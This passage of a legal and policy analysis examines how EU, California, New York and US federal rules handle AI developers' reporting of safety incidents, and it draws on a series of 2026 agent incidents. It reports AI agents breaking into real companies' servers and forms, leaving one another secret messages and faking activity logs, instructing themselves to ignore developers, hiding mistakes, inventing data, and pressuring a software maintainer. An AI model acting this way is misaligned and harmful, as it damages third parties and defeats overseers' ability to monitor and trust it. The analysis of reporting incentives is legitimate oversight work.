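The weakest part of the duty is the word "serious". Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline obviously applies when a model misbehaves without causing concrete harm. OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that the company had filed no formal report on its agents' activity in May at RubyGems, a software registry,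 according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv takes this as a sign that OpenAI may interpret the duty narrowly. If OpenAI did have to report the May incident promptly, it missed the deadline before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission's safest argument would then be that the breach continued after August 2.

### Whether the Act covers failures in testing

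A developer may have had no duty to report if the failure happened in an internal test. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, as quoted in a memorandum by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by DAC Beachcroft, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before companies place them on the market. The exemption could matter a great deal, because OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never released.

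Those who think such failures fall outside the Act point to its structure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing things on the market. On a strict reading, a company has no duties for a model it never sells or puts to use. Gori himself says only that there is no clear consensus.

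The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the Commission has the powers it needs. Signatories to the code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models the Act leaves out.

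The Commission's position is easiest to defend for a model that later reaches the market. Releasing the model makes the company its provider, so an authority could reasonably look back at how the company handled it during development. But it is odd for the duty to depend on later events. A test failure in March might become a breach only because the company released the model in June, and a developer deciding in March whether to report can't always know what it will release.

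Apollo Research argues instead that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, and that Article 2(8) exempts only the time before any deployment, internal or external. The Act would then cover an agent that the company's own engineers use every day, but not one still undergoing evaluation. The exemption also doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that has broken into another company's servers is operating in the real world, but the break-in may not count as such testing because nobody planned it as a test.

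Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This uncertainty discourages reporting, as does doubt about whether an old near miss was reportable. The code's assurance that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing doesn't help, because a developer may worry instead that reporting would concede that the Act covers its tests.

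### Admissions and false answers

The assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing appears in a recital, an introductory clause, of the code's safety chapter. It is worded as something the signatories "recognise", not as a promise by the Commission about how it will use their reports. The law firm act legal compares it with data breach notifications under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, and doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Marriott's notification of its breach was not an admission, but it gave the UK regulator a case to investigate. The company paid a fine of £18.4 million, after the regulator had first proposed about £99 million and taken account of its efforts to limit the damage.

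The Act is stricter about answers to the Commission's questions. Under Article 101, failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, is a breach in itself, and a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a misleading answer can be fined on its own. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent of turnover for failing to comply with information requests, but Article 101 sets a single ceiling of 3 percent for all the breaches it lists.

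This gives the Commission a way around the doubt over the first year. Suppose a developer failed to report an incident in September 2025. A court might well rule out a fine for that. But if the Commission asks the developer in November 2026 to list its incidents and the developer leaves this one out, the incomplete answer is a new breach, committed after the fining power began. The Commission then has until at least November 2031 to penalize it. The Commission did ask OpenAI and Anthropic that month how many incidents had happened, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

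A company that gives an incomplete answer also remains exposed after its case is closed. Article 6 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A developer that discloses one incident and hides three others can't rely on the closure to protect it over the hidden three. This raises the penalty for concealment but not for honest answers, which is the approach the economic models support.

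### No promised credit for coming forward

The Act treats self-reporting differently depending on who breaks the rules. Article 99(7) lists the factors national authorities must consider when they fine companies such as makers and users of high-risk AI systems. Article 101 gives the Commission a much shorter list for fining model providers.

| Factor in setting the fine | Article 99(7): other companies | Article 101: model providers |
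|---|---|---|
| Nature, gravity and duration of the breach | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the company itself notified the breach | Yes | Not listed |
| Cooperation with the authority | Yes | Not listed |
| Action to reduce the harm | Yes | Not listed |
| Commitments to the Commission or in a code of practice | Not listed | Yes |

So a company that sells an AI hiring tool and reports its own breach to its national authority can cite self-reporting as a factor listed in the Act, but the developer of the underlying model cannot. The Commission must still set a proportionate fine, and the Court of Justice can reduce it, so a self-report may well help the developer in practice. But the developer can't work out in advance by how much. Reporting is worthwhile only if the developer expects to pay less than if it stayed silent, and the Act gives it no basis for expecting that.

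This matters most to a developer that has already missed a deadline. The law requires developers to report a new incident on time, so the main risk in reporting one is that the report reveals other failures. Once the deadline has passed, a report also proves that the developer was late, and the Act offers no definite benefit for reporting.

The Commission runs a leniency program for cartels under its own notice, but neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation contains anything similar for AI models. The nearest equivalent is in Article 93, which lets a provider offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the settlements that companies reach in EU competition cases without a finding that they broke the law. It is a poor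 substitute for leniency because the commitments address a continuing risk rather than a past failure to report. The invitation to the dialogue also restarts the five-year limitation period, and the Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments.

In its guidelines, the Commission promises "increased trust" to companies that sign the code. Christoph notes that other providers can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Since a request can restart the limitation period, a company that doesn't sign may remain exposed to fines for longer.

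Most contact with the AI Office is less formal than this. In its FAQ, the office says its first tool of choice is technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's safety practices with the company. It says these will continue and perhaps intensify now that it has formal powers, which it may use where dialogue isn't sufficient. A developer unsure whether an old near miss was reportable could raise it there with much less burden than in a formal case. However, the office doesn't promise in the FAQ to keep what a company says in a dialogue out of a later investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents after their agents broke into other organizations. According to Constantin, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By December 2026 it was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, according to *EU Readies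 First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

Volunteering documents does not restart the five-year period, because only the Commission's own actions do that. But a provider that the Commission accuses of a breach can see the evidence on file, and under Article 9(2) of the implementing regulation, a company that volunteers documents consents to this by doing so. A company compelled to supply documents is told that others may see them, but does not consent by supplying them. Volunteering documents loses a company little if the case is against that company, since it already has them.

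The rule matters more when the accused is another company. If a developer volunteers logs showing that a rival's agent attacked its servers, along with notes on its own weak defenses, the rival would receive redacted versions of any documents that the Commission cites in its findings. A few outside lawyers and experts working for the rival could normally read the originals. The recipients may use the documents only in that case and in related proceedings under the AI Act, so this route does not supply evidence for private lawsuits. A developer has little to fear from Article 9(2) if its failure involved only its own systems, but it may prefer to wait for a formal request if the incident also involved a competitor.

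## United States rules: California, New York and the federal government

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act, so the laws that specifically require frontier developers to report safety failures come from the states. California's has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both cover far fewer failures than the AI Act, and neither guarantees a lower penalty for a company that reports its own breach.

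### What California requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only a "large" one, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined for failing to. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

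- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
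- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Unlike the EU's final report, it doesn't have to cover related near misses, so it reveals less of a company's history.

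The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer can also be liable for breaking its own published safety framework, which must explain how it responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. So a company that describes an event it had no duty to report might reveal that it ignored its own framework.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get one by requesting it from the state. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may still share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The exemption covers only requests for government records, so it does not stop a judge from ordering a developer to give its copy to a plaintiff.

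The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exception helps a company that announces two incidents and later finds a third in its logs, because correcting the record doesn't automatically make the first announcement a violation. But it applies only to statements, so a developer that honestly but wrongly decides an incident isn't reportable has no equivalent defense for failing to report it, though a court could treat the violation as less severe.

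### How far back California can reach

SB 53 contains no limitation period, no rule on conduct before 2026, no reduced penalty for self-reports and no limit on their use as evidence. General California law fills some of these gaps. Section 340 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows one year to sue for a penalty that a statute makes payable to the state, and a court would probably apply it to SB 53.

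A one-year limit on seeking the fine does little to encourage late reporting. Suppose a developer discovers a critical incident on March 1, 2026 and doesn't report it. The report is overdue after March 16. If the year starts then, the developer is safe from the fine by the middle of March 2027, possibly before anyone outside knows about the incident. If the year starts only when the state learns of the breach, waiting is much riskier. SB 53 doesn't settle when the year starts.

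California courts apply a presumption against retroactivity like the one in *Landgraf*. But the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, not when the incident occurs. If a developer searches its logs in February 2027 and finds a critical incident from November 2025, the plain wording gives it 15 days to report. A fine for not reporting would be ordinary lookback enforcement, because the failure to report would have occurred in 2027. If the developer had found the incident in December 2025, it would have had no duty to report then, and it is unclear whether one would have arisen on January 1, 2026.

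SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, which makes the one-year limit less important. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, has a four-year limitation period. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the attorney general relied on that law and on a public nuisance claim in the November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. It lists no claim under SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own published findings about its agents.

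The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so even 100 violations each would cost them only $500,000 in total. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of related profits, and court orders changing how OpenAI tests its models, and these could cost far more. A waiver of the SB 53 fine would not have protected the company from any of these demands.

### New York's RAISE Act

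New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, finds that the two laws define a critical safety incident the same way and use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

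New York's rules differ from California's mainly in the deadline. A developer must report to New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company whose staff argue for two weeks about what an agent did may therefore be late, and their messages would show when the 72 hours began. As in California, an imminent danger of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

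The department must consider passing reports to the state attorney general, who can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so admitting an old breach could triple the maximum for the next. This discourages companies from admitting old breaches, but it also gives those with a violation on record more reason to report new incidents on time.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
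|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Time limit for penalties | None in the statute; probably one year under general law | None in the terms Gluck sets out; probably three years under general law |
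| Promised discount for self-reports | None | None in the terms Gluck sets out |

New York's three-year period comes from its general rule for penalties created by statute. Incidents from before 2027 raise the same question as in California. A developer that confirmed an incident in November 2026 had no duty under the RAISE Act to report it, but a developer that first has reason to suspect the same incident in January 2027 arguably has one. New York can resolve such questions more easily than California because the act lets regulators write rules. The Department of Financial Services might, for example, explain how to report an incident that a company finds years later. It is less clear whether the department could also promise leniency, since the attorney general brings the penalty cases.

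### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, but the breach did not trigger the reporting duty in California's SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

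Arnold and Llerena reached a similar view in July by going through the four categories. Three require actual harm of a kind that the breach did not cause. The fourth does not, but all its elements must be present. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to show was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach caused little financial damage and no injuries. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), omits the fourth category and describes only reports of death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

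The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow testified. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is close to what the fourth category describes, though it doesn't by itself establish a catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion is probably still right, but it is less clear-cut than it appeared at the hearing.

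A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law provides for annual recommendations on three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It doesn't provide for them on the definition of a critical safety incident, so lowering the threshold for an incident requires new legislation. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or testing, including conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The legislative session ended ten days after the request, on August 31 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

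### What a high threshold does to incentives

SB 53 imposes no penalty for not reporting an event that falls below the threshold. Leniency can't encourage developers to report these events because there is no fine to reduce. With no savings from reporting, any downside to it is a reason to stay silent.

A voluntary report may also have less protection than a required one. The public records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident", and a report of something less serious may not qualify, although other exemptions might apply. Developers must also explain on the state's form why the incident qualifies, so a developer that reports a doubtful case as a precaution has to argue in writing that it meets the legal definition. That argument would be awkward for the developer if the same agents caused a worse incident a year later.

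Most near misses were never reportable in California, so a developer that discloses old ones isn't admitting that it missed a deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could publish accounts of their 2026 incidents without conceding a breach of SB 53's reporting duty. This may have made disclosure easier, though it can't have been OpenAI's only reason, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

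Lowering the threshold would remove some of that advantage. It would set a deadline for reporting events that a company can now disclose without admitting a late report, and a company that missed the deadline would have a breach to hide. A lower threshold would still produce more information if companies complied, and every competitor would have to report too. But the legislature would also have to decide what happens to companies that report late, which SB 53 leaves to the attorney general's discretion.

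Outsiders can't yet tell how the current rule is working. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, combined figures every year starting in 2027.

### The federal position

Federal officials seek reports of many more failures than California does, but they rely mostly on requests. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, has demanded immediate disclosure and ordered a reporting process. In October 2026, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cyber defense) issued voluntary practices that define both control incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face breach easily fits the definition of a control incident, which doesn't require an outside victim.

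Shielding a report from state attorneys general or private plaintiffs generally takes an act of Congress, so a task force's demand or a set of voluntary practices cannot give reporters much legal protection. Voluntary practices can also increase a developer's legal risk. A company that follows them will have records in which its own staff label past events as control incidents, and a plaintiff can cite the practices as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

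California could also make federal guidance binding on some companies. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but would violate California law if it failed to meet that standard.

Federal enforcement has continued alongside the requests for cooperation. WilmerHale notes that AI executives met President Trump in late September to endorse an approach favoring self-regulation. Within days, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Federal law generally allows five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so what a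 company voluntarily tells one agency about its past may include conduct that another can still penalize.

The firmest federal duty is a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The rule covers Alphabet and Meta but not privately held developers, and a break-in at someone else's company may not be material to a very large business. Missing the deadline does not by itself count as securities fraud under the commission's main antifraud rule, but this protection does not extend to what companies disclose when they file.

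Bills in Congress would go further. One would require developers to report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and a Senate proposal would let the Commerce Department seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable care. Merken and Scarcella mention no protection for those who report in either proposal. If a duty of care became law, the presumption in *Landgraf* would normally keep it from applying to earlier conduct, but a developer's old incident reports could still show what the developer knew when the duty began.

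In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress barred federal and state regulators from basing enforcement on information they obtained solely through a company's report to CISA. The act also keeps the report out of evidence in court, but not the underlying logs and emails. It applies to operators of critical infrastructure, so whether it covers a frontier developer depends on how CISA's rules define those operators.

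## The AI agent incidents of 2026: what was disclosed, and what followed

From July to October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to more than a dozen cases in which their AI agents had taken unauthorized actions. They continued to admit to such cases after August 2, when the European Commission gained the power to fine them. This is only weak evidence that the threat of penalties doesn't silence developers, because few of the cases put a company at clear risk of a penalty for failing to report, and much else changed in the same months.

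### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of July 11, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face noticed within days, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company told law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists, but it did not know whose model had attacked it.

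OpenAI discovered its involvement four days later. According to the timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a security alert on July 19 led staff to unusual activity on the company's own systems. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI announced the incident only two days after the alert, but about eight weeks after the first warning sign. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't grasp what it meant, and the tests resumed. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

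It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's announcement was. Hugging Face had not identified the attacker, so OpenAI disclosed something nobody else yet knew. But it was unlikely to stay secret, because forensic specialists were investigating and Hugging Face had already written that the attacker's software looked like a tool for security research.

By July 24, the announcement had led AI executives to call on OpenAI for more details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions at a media event, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26, the same day as the independent review by METR and Redwood Research.

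OpenAI also disclosed more as its staff searched further. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used other people's accounts on four more services during the same episode, and a few accounts during other tests. The August account added a July 9 break-in at a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. It also traced the agents' unauthorized messages to one another back to May 12. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described another case on July 20, in which it paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

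### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic found three occasions when Claude models, told to break into practice software, had broken into real companies instead. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed. Anthropic told the companies and Irregular, a testing contractor, on Monday, July 27, and announced the findings that Thursday. It said Irregular had given the models internet access through a misunderstanding.

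Anthropic's disclosure is the best example from 2026 of a developer reporting failures that it could probably have kept to itself. It came forward even though it had just watched the press pursue OpenAI for a week. A less flattering reading is that late July was a relatively easy time to confess, because the three smaller break-ins attracted less attention beside the Hugging Face attack than they would have on their own. Meta disclosed a similar case within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

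Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins prompted members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar to demand information about them on August 10. Anthropic replied on August 24. Casar's office then sent a follow-up letter listing questions that the company had "failed to fully answer". They included which models, tests and period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents.

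There were four incidents. On September 9, Anthropic described another, from January, which its own search had missed even though the company had strong reasons to search well. It found the incident in August while assembling transcripts that METR, an outside evaluator, had requested.

### Cases that outsiders brought to light

On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attacked real people and organizations during one of the institute's tests. The first letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic said the institute had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" and that there was no evidence of an escape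 from a secure environment, according to CNN (2026). Anthropic had no say over disclosure, because the institute ran the test and held the records.

Outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, and the company confirmed the "wiki incident" in September. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) accuse OpenAI of keeping the incident quiet for weeks. They aren't neutral, since they help whistleblowers at AI companies and oppose leaving the companies to police themselves. But they also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on its delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the EU about the wiki.

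More cases followed in late September, when press reports described OpenAI agents interfering with an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. Koch adds that a member of Congress accused the company of "refusing to tell" lawmakers about other incidents.

### OpenAI's six further cases and its deadlines

On September 16, OpenAI published six more cases that, as far as is known, no outsider was about to reveal. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such text. Another model, still in training, tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. A third searched GitHub for other people's exposed access keys and made up earnings figures when it couldn't get them. Models also used an internal file store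 to pass answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In the remaining cases, models uploaded users' files or test files to public websites without asking. The earliest case dated from October 2025.

None of these resembles the harms that California's law lists. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common disclosure standard and that the company was taking the step voluntarily.

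OpenAI also set itself deadlines. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and safety staff assign it to a track. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which will generally be complex cases involving third parties, take longer. So the six- and 12-day targets mostly cover failures inside OpenAI, while a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could take longer to disclose. The company says it may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, and that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

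### The police tip and the visa forms

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came on October 9. It covers models that ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data or on their own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the effects minimal and the behavior much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

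Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up sighting to the police through a form. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and the use of personal data, but not submitting forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

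The other forms were visa applications. Hoefer explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

Anthropic sent the police tip nine days before it told three companies about the July findings, but its first search covered hacking tests, and the tip came from a test of ordinary web tasks. A company can search more than a hundred thousand records in good faith and still miss a kind of failure it wasn't looking for.

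### The record side by side

The intervals below come from the dates that the companies and the press have published. "Unclear" means that those dates don't settle the interval.

| Incident | Who noticed first | From event to detection | From detection to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, though OpenAI staff had seen warning signs | Under a week for Hugging Face; eight days for OpenAI | Two days from OpenAI's alert; eight weeks from the first warning signs |
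| Three companies (Anthropic) | Anthropic, searching its records | Unclear | About three days |
| Fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic) | Anthropic, preparing records for METR | About seven months | One to six weeks |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | Unclear; outside investigators made it public | Unclear | Weeks, according to Koch |
| Six cases of September 16 (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear; up to 11 months from event to disclosure |
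| False police tip (Anthropic) | Anthropic | More than two months | One to three weeks |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear; up to five months from event to disclosure |

Where both times are known, detecting an incident usually took longer than disclosing it once detected. OpenAI's deadlines, like the 15 days in California's law, limit only the time from detection to disclosure. A developer could meet all of them and still tell the police about a false tip ten weeks late, because the deadlines don't start until someone detects the problem.

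| Incident | Told directly | Did the law require a report? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, owners of other accounts, the AI Office | Not in California; disputed in the EU | Delayed training runs, an EU information request, a lawsuit by California |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | For the first three, the companies and Irregular | Not in California; disputed in the EU | Letters from Congress, an EU information request |
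| German-language wiki | The AI Office | Unsettled in the EU | Press and congressional questions about other cases |
| Six cases of September 16 | Nobody named | No, according to OpenAI | New internal disclosure procedure |
| Police tip and visa forms | Each agency, the White House | Probably not, since the effects were minimal | Police criticism; Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |

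The answers for California are based on the view of the state official who testified in August, and the answers for Europe depend on whether the AI Act's research exemption covers failures that happen during testing.

### What the authorities did

The AI Office sent its formal requests after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, told the AI Act's scientific panel on October 9 that the first requests had gone out. According to Constantin, she said in Dublin on October 14 that they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. That same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

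On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. Officially, the Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings in December, that will be about five months after OpenAI's announcement.

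Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is a different breach from reporting late. Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If it does, a prompt report would protect a developer against a fine for not reporting, but it would also give the Commission facts for a case over the failure to assess risks. Similarly, the complaint in California's suit against OpenAI draws on the company's own published findings.

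The EU has so far treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. OpenAI spoke after its victim had gone public, whereas Anthropic looked for break-ins that nobody had noticed and then told the victims. Both received requests and may face proceedings within weeks of each other. The Commission could still treat Anthropic more leniently when it decides on a fine, though the Act doesn't list coming forward among the factors for model providers. That decision will probably influence other developers with old incidents in their logs more than any general assurance about reports.

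In the United States, the companies' disclosures prompted officials to ask for more. The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic's October announcement, and within days it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process, as Hoefer recounts.

### How silence fails

A developer that doesn't report a failure is counting on nobody else revealing it. The 2026 incidents came out through hacked third parties, outside evaluators and staff, each of which misses some failures.

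Hacked third parties notice when an attack does visible damage. Hugging Face noticed, but Anthropic's three targets didn't, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect that a spam tip came from an AI system. Even a victim that notices may not know who attacked it.

Evaluators can connect an attack with the company behind it because they see the developer's records. They normally see only what the developer gives them, though METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to its fourth case. Evaluators who work inside a company with "employee-like access" can look further. Altman called such access "a great idea" in September, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House later that month commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

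Employees often learn of a safety failure before outsiders do. An OpenAI team saw an agent on the internet in late May, weeks before Hugging Face had anything to detect. California's law protects whistleblowers, and OpenAI's new procedure lets staff who disagree with a decision not to disclose take it to senior leadership. That procedure keeps the dispute inside the company, so it raises the chance of discovery only if employees believe they could safely report it to outsiders.

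Suppose a victim has a 40 percent chance of exposing a given incident, an evaluator 30 percent and an employee 20 percent, independently of one another. The chance that none of them exposes it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 percent, so the incident comes out about two times in three. In practice they do affect one another. Hugging Face's report led to OpenAI's, which led to Anthropic's search and Congress's questions. One company's exposure therefore makes it riskier for every other company to hide its old incidents.

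Whether two in three is enough depends on the costs that no regulator controls. Take the fines from the earlier example, 100 for a silent company that the authority catches and 20 for one that reports, and let C be the cost of lawsuits and lost business once the failure is known. Silence costs p(100 + C) and reporting costs 20 + C, so reporting is cheaper when

p > (20 + C) / (100 + C).

If C is 100, the chance of discovery must exceed 60 percent, so a two-in-three chance is enough. If C is 400, it must exceed 84 percent, so at two in three the company stays silent. For a large developer with a lot of business to lose, discovery must therefore be very likely before it makes reporting worthwhile by itself. The formula leaves out that customers may punish a company more for hiding a failure than for having one, which would favor reporting.

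### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Brockman had signed the White House accord two days earlier. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They reject this, and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because an IT error had left her with access, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch says OpenAI then repeated its accusation without giving further evidence, and cites the dismissals as proof that companies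 can't police themselves.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer has good reasons to control what confidential material its staff give evaluators, and without that control companies would be slower to let evaluators in. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, employees who deal with evaluators now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared, and may decide to share less. Fewer failures would then come out through evaluators or staff, so the company would take less risk by not reporting them.

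### What the sequence can show

The argument that lookback enforcement doesn't stop disclosure is based on timing. The Commission's powers began on August 2, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed old failures on September 9, September 16 and October 9. If fear of penalties for past failures had been decisive, we would expect them to have kept quiet.

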